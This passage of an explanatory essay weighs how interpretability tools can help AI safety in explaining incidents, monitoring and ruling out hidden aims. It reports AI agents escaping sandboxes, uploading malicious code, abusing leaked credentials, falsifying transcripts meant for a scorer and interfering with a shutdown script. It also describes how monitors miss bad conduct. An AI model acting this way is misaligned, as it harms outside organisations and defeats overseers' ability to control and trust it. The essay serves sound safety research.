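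They also tried to reduce made-up claims. For the last 50 steps of training, they rewarded claims that a language model acting as judge could confirm from the text or from likely continuations, and penalized claims it could show to be false. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, with little harm on most other tests. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged instead. In either case, the reward did not cover claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not check them. The reward makes those claims more trustworthy only if greater accuracy about the text carries over to them.

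More training of the usual kind doesn't reliably help either. All of Bazzani and Mossing's test scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing methods for maths problems and the period of a book, and stopped getting better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances. They cite a study in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

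## What incomplete reading can and cannot do for safety

A method that misses much of what a model computes, or sometimes produces false findings, can still be useful for safety, depending on what people want from it. Investigators might want to explain an incident they already know about. A company might want to flag bad conduct as it happens, or to rule out hidden aims before it releases a model.

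Of these uses, explaining a known incident best tolerates incomplete reading. Investigators know that something went wrong and roughly where to look, and they can spend weeks checking each idea with other methods. A monitor has to classify millions of episodes in which bad conduct is rare, so even with a low false alarm rate, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. For ruling out hidden aims, misses matter most, because finding nothing is reassuring only if the method would probably have detected a hidden aim had there been one.

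### Explaining a known incident

In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

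While doing this, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. In its first report, in July, Anthropic largely accepted that the models had believed this. The later investigation examined whether the evidence justified the belief and whether Mythos 5 really held it.

Most of the answer came from experiments on text. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning for only 1% of actions. The investigators also edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan and ran it again from there. When they added signs of a real internet, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to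 88%. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. None of these experiments required access to its activations.

The interpretability tools added hints that the model had unspoken doubts about whether its environment was simulated. In sentences where the model called the environment simulated, the template lens detected words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Of 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated, 44 (19%) had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanation indicating that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text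 indicated this.

Some of those explanations are ambiguous. One mentions that a real payment page had loaded, which could just mean that the page worked. The model was also reading output from real systems, so its activations might reflect that output rather than a belief about it. Running the same analysis on an exercise that really was simulated would help distinguish these possibilities.

The investigators also interrupted the transcript to ask Mythos 5 whether it might be causing harm. In 4% of the answers that denied causing harm (103 of 2,430), the NLA explanations consistently described the model as rationalising. Anthropic points out that the NLA might only be describing the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

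A check on another model, an internal research model, was meant to address this. The model wrote in 225 of 300 answers that it would not attack a real target, then carried on with the task in 210 of them. The NLA found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of those 210, and in none of the answers where the model treated the target as real and stopped. This is mildly encouraging, but the rate was low. If the comparison group was the remaining 15 answers, it would show no signs about half the time even if the underlying rate were the same.

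Anthropic calls the interpretability results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both depend on the model knowing and honestly reporting why it acted, which was partly what the investigators wanted to find out. The investigators only read Mythos 5's activations. Interpretability could contribute more if they also intervened, for instance by strengthening the model's representation of a real environment and checking whether it stopped.

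Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Neel Nanda described a Google DeepMind investigation of a model that interfered with a shutdown script while solving maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish its task. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, it stopped resisting. They had planned to use more elaborate tools if necessary, but reading the reasoning and changing the prompt was enough.

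### What outside investigators had to work with

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark that OpenAI was running escaped their sandboxes and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. That ruled out both rerunning edited transcripts and reading the model's activations.

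The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. The agents expected a scorer to read them and had looked into ways of altering them. METR found successful falsifications, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better ones that it had missed. Activations recorded during the run would have been a useful second source if the agents couldn't alter those too. According to Henry, neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report contains the words "activation" or "interpretability".

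Besides access, the limits of interpretability techniques were an obstacle. Nanda, Smith and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length. The Anthropic runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. An investigator can't study every activation from a run that long, and one using a method that explains a single token at a time needs another way to choose which token to explain.

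The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, faced a similar question about its own tests. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In August, the institute's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed the scenario was fictional, according to Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October.

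METR is also investigating the four incidents from Anthropic's own exercises. The broad access that Anthropic describes consists of transcripts and conversations with employees. An independent check of the NLA results would also require the activations, or the ability to run the model and record them.

### Flagging bad conduct as it happens

Suppose that one episode in 10,000 involves bad conduct, and that a monitor catches 90% of bad episodes and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In a million episodes, it would produce these results:

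| | Bad episodes | Harmless episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 |

The share of alarms that are right is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

so more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. Catching all of the bad episodes instead of 90% would hardly help, because it would add only 10 correct alarms.

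A second check helps far more. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 81 bad episodes and about 100 harmless ones will trigger both, so about 45% of the remaining alarms will be correct. However, requiring both checks to trigger means missing 19% of the bad episodes.

Anthropic used two stages to search about 481 million transcripts for further incidents. First, a scan that used little compute flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Those incidents involved only seven runs, so nearly all the flagged transcripts were harmless or less serious.

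How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what an alarm does. A false alarm does little harm if it only sends a transcript to another model for review, but it does more if it blocks a customer's work. Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three incidents it studied in depth, and a single flag can end a session. But Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations, because they would flag much of the work being tested.

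Anthropic also tested two monitors it had not built for these incidents. One was the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each proposed action before it runs. The other was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards.

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Would probably have missed it, flagging about 1% of actions |
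| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Would have caught it, flagging about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have caught it, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it |

The offline monitor failed to flag Mythos 5's actions because it, too, accepted the model's claims that its environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the model's actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions. A monitor that uses activations might also avoid relying on the model's account. But if Mythos 5's activations also represented the environment as simulated, that monitor could make the same error. In only 19% of the relevant actions did the NLA detect signs that the model represented the environment as real.

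Monitoring a model requires less understanding of its activations than explaining it does. A linear probe only has to produce a score that separates good episodes from bad ones, which it can do without anyone knowing how the model computed anything. A readable account of the activations could still help a reviewer decide which alarms are real, provided it doesn't make the same errors as the probe. Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector, because the model may learn to avoid detection while continuing the bad behaviour.

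### Less of the reasoning reaches the page

The most widely used alternative to reading activations is to read what the model writes while it reasons. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2, 2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

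Two recent results suggest that written reasoning is already becoming less useful for monitoring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites an OpenAI report that monitoring written reasoning works less well for GPT-6 Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. His post gives no figures for either change, so it doesn't show how much less effective monitoring has become. Consistent with these results, Redwood Research estimates that the length of task leading models can do without writing out their reasoning has roughly doubled every year.

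A model that can solve a problem silently won't necessarily do so when it has room to write. In the Wiblin interview, Nanda argues that people often judge written reasoning by the wrong standard. Models sometimes give reasons that can't be the real ones. Asked whether magnesium has a larger atomic number than aluminium, and then the reverse, a model may say yes both times and argue for each answer. For safety, he says, it matters more whether a model could scheme or sabotage code without revealing it in its reasoning, which is harder than rationalising a short answer.

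By that standard, a model's ability to reason silently matters most once it is enough for the harmful task. A model that can silently do planning that would take a human a few minutes still has to write things down to run an attack lasting many hours. But it might not have to write down the part that reveals its purpose, because deciding to insert a security flaw could take much less thought than writing the code around it.

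OpenAI still finds written reasoning valuable. After the Hugging Face incident, it said the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Activation monitors are therefore more plausible as an addition to text monitors than as a replacement, at least while models continue to reason at length in words.

### Ruling out hidden aims

Suppose that an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. A method covers 25% of the places where the aim could show up, roughly the share of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs gave satisfying insight. Where it does cover them, it detects the aim 90% of the time, and it never raises a false alarm. If p is the initial suspicion, c the coverage and d the detection rate, the suspicion that remains after the method finds nothing is

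p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)] = 0.0775 / 0.9775 ≈ 7.9%

So the search lowers a 10% suspicion only to about 8%. Raising coverage helps as follows:

| Coverage | Suspicion after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 75% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 1.1% |

Repeating the search may not reduce the suspicion much, because every search may miss the same parts of the computation. If the aim lies in a part that the method never covers, no number of repetitions will find it, so with 25% coverage the suspicion can't fall below 7.7%. If each of ten searches instead had an independent 22.5% chance of finding the aim, finding nothing in all ten would reduce the suspicion to about 0.9%.

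These figures are illustrative, and a quarter may be too high. A hidden aim might affect the model only in rare circumstances, so even a perfect reading of a forward pass on ordinary text might find no trace of it. Evaluators would also need to find inputs that trigger the aim. In Anthropic's auditing game, auditors using NLAs found the model's secret at most 15% of the time. If that were the detection rate for a real hidden aim, finding nothing would lower the probability that the model has one from 10% to 8.6%.

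Finding a problem is much more informative than finding none. If a method never raised false alarms, a single detection would prove there was a problem, even at 25% coverage. Real methods do raise false alarms, but a suspicious reading still gives investigators something specific to test. Nanda, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

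Access to a model's internals can also make other tests more informative. In tests before its 2025 release, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but in more than 80% of them its output expressed suspicion of a test. The researchers found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion, some of them by comparing a statement that a scenario was fictional with a statement that it was real. When they steered the model away from these directions, its outputs expressed less suspicion, and with some directions it took misaligned actions. Henry gives the rate as 8 to 9% at most and between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

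The rate of zero therefore made the model look better behaved than it would be if it didn't suspect a test. That doesn't mean the model was scheming. Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded it of its principles, and even the worst rate was no higher than its predecessor's 11%. Nanda, Smith and colleagues stress that it is hard to show that such a change comes from removing awareness of the test and not from side effects of the steering. Steering with random directions gives useful evidence on this, but a random direction probably disturbs the model less than one it uses.

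The same problem affects the newest models. In Anthropic's simulations of the incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer models behaved better in the institute's scenario. The explanation could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. Researchers could gather evidence on this with the kind of steering used on Sonnet 4.5, without tracing a full circuit.

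### How much understanding safety needs

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a long-run aspiration to give models a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding problems such as deception and power-seeking. Anthropic's goal, he wrote, was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more cautious in his own forecast, saying he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. He worried that very powerful AI could arrive before then, as soon as 2026 or 2027.

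He argues first that the alternatives are weak. A deceptive model will act as if it is safe, so asking it about its intentions is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Without evidence from inside the model, he argues, neither people who worry about deception nor sceptics can prove their case. He also thinks partial progress is useful, since each advance makes some problems easier to diagnose.

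If a method detected 90% of problems of every kind, finding nothing would reduce a 10% suspicion to about 1%. Detecting "most model problems" is a weaker goal, because the missed ones could be exactly those that a model hides. Even that goal seems some way off, since Anthropic says its pre-release auditing, which isn't limited to interpretability, gave no warning that Mythos 5 was misaligned to this degree.

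Nanda thinks deep and reliable reading is probably out of reach, at least before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems. His interview with Wiblin includes an example of how easily researchers can misread a success. In one experiment, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. But later work found that if a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered "Rome". The edit seems to have added a new association strong enough to outweigh the old one. Someone who believed they had deleted dangerous knowledge from a model this way would be wrong, and the knowledge might be fairly easy to recover.

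He still considers a moderately reliable detector very valuable as one of several safeguards. Suppose a text monitor misses 20% of bad episodes and an activation monitor misses 70%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 14%. If the activation monitor catches only episodes that the text monitor also catches, together they still miss 20%. On this view, an interpretability method should be judged partly by whether it catches what other methods miss, so a method that is mediocre overall can still be useful.

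In December 2025, the interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind drew practical conclusions from this. Nanda, Smith and colleagues recommend choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable version of it in today's models, and trying the simplest methods first. For example, researchers can try to find a goal that others have secretly trained into a model. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and thinks it would have learned faster by testing what they were good for than by improving their reconstruction scores. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that SAEs were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better once researchers knew which concept they wanted, as with harmful prompts. The Sonnet 4.5 result fits this pattern, since SAEs did no better than a vector from a single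 pair of prompts.

There are serious objections to this approach. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that judging interpretability against methods that don't look inside the model favours whatever improves the chosen metric, even if it produces no understanding. A commenter on Nanda, Smith and colleagues' post adds that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin would have struggled to give one. The DeepMind researchers do leave room for curiosity, suggesting a limited period of exploration, usually two weeks, before looking for a task that can test the result, though work like Newton's would need longer. Their tasks can also measure understanding, for example when researchers have to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving.

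Leo Gao, who worked on large SAEs at OpenAI, defends full understanding as the goal. The strongest reason to keep that goal is that other approaches have no good answer to hidden aims. A safe model and one that only appears safe may behave identically in every test, and a probe trained on known examples of deception may not recognise a new kind. Understanding the mechanism could reveal the difference, and that understanding might still hold in unfamiliar situations. The small, testable circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models are some evidence of progress, though not yet at the scale of the models people use. Commercial interest in such work continues, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

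Anthropic's interpretability team, long the most prominent group pursuing the ambitious programme, has moved closer to DeepMind's position. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

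The argument for this shift is that the need is now immediate. Models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. If models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative, a crude tool that works this year could prevent more harm than a much better one that arrives after the most dangerous models do.

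The disagreement is partly factual. Amodei expected reliable diagnosis within a decade, whereas Nanda sees no path to it in the time available. Nanda's team points to the approximation errors of SAEs, which show no sign of disappearing, and to self-repair, which makes interventions hard to interpret. The team also disagrees with defenders of full understanding about whether understanding today's models more deeply would carry over to later models better than a collection of practical tools would.

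Nanda and Amodei also disagree about what safety requires. Nanda thinks no single method should have to guarantee that a model is safe, so a detector that misses many things can still be worth using. Amodei also values partial progress, but he considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful and autonomous systems work. Ruling out hidden aims before releasing such a system would take far more complete reading than any current method provides, or some other source of assurance. But tools that are often wrong can already help people catch more incidents and explain them better, as long as other evidence can expose the tools' mistakes.
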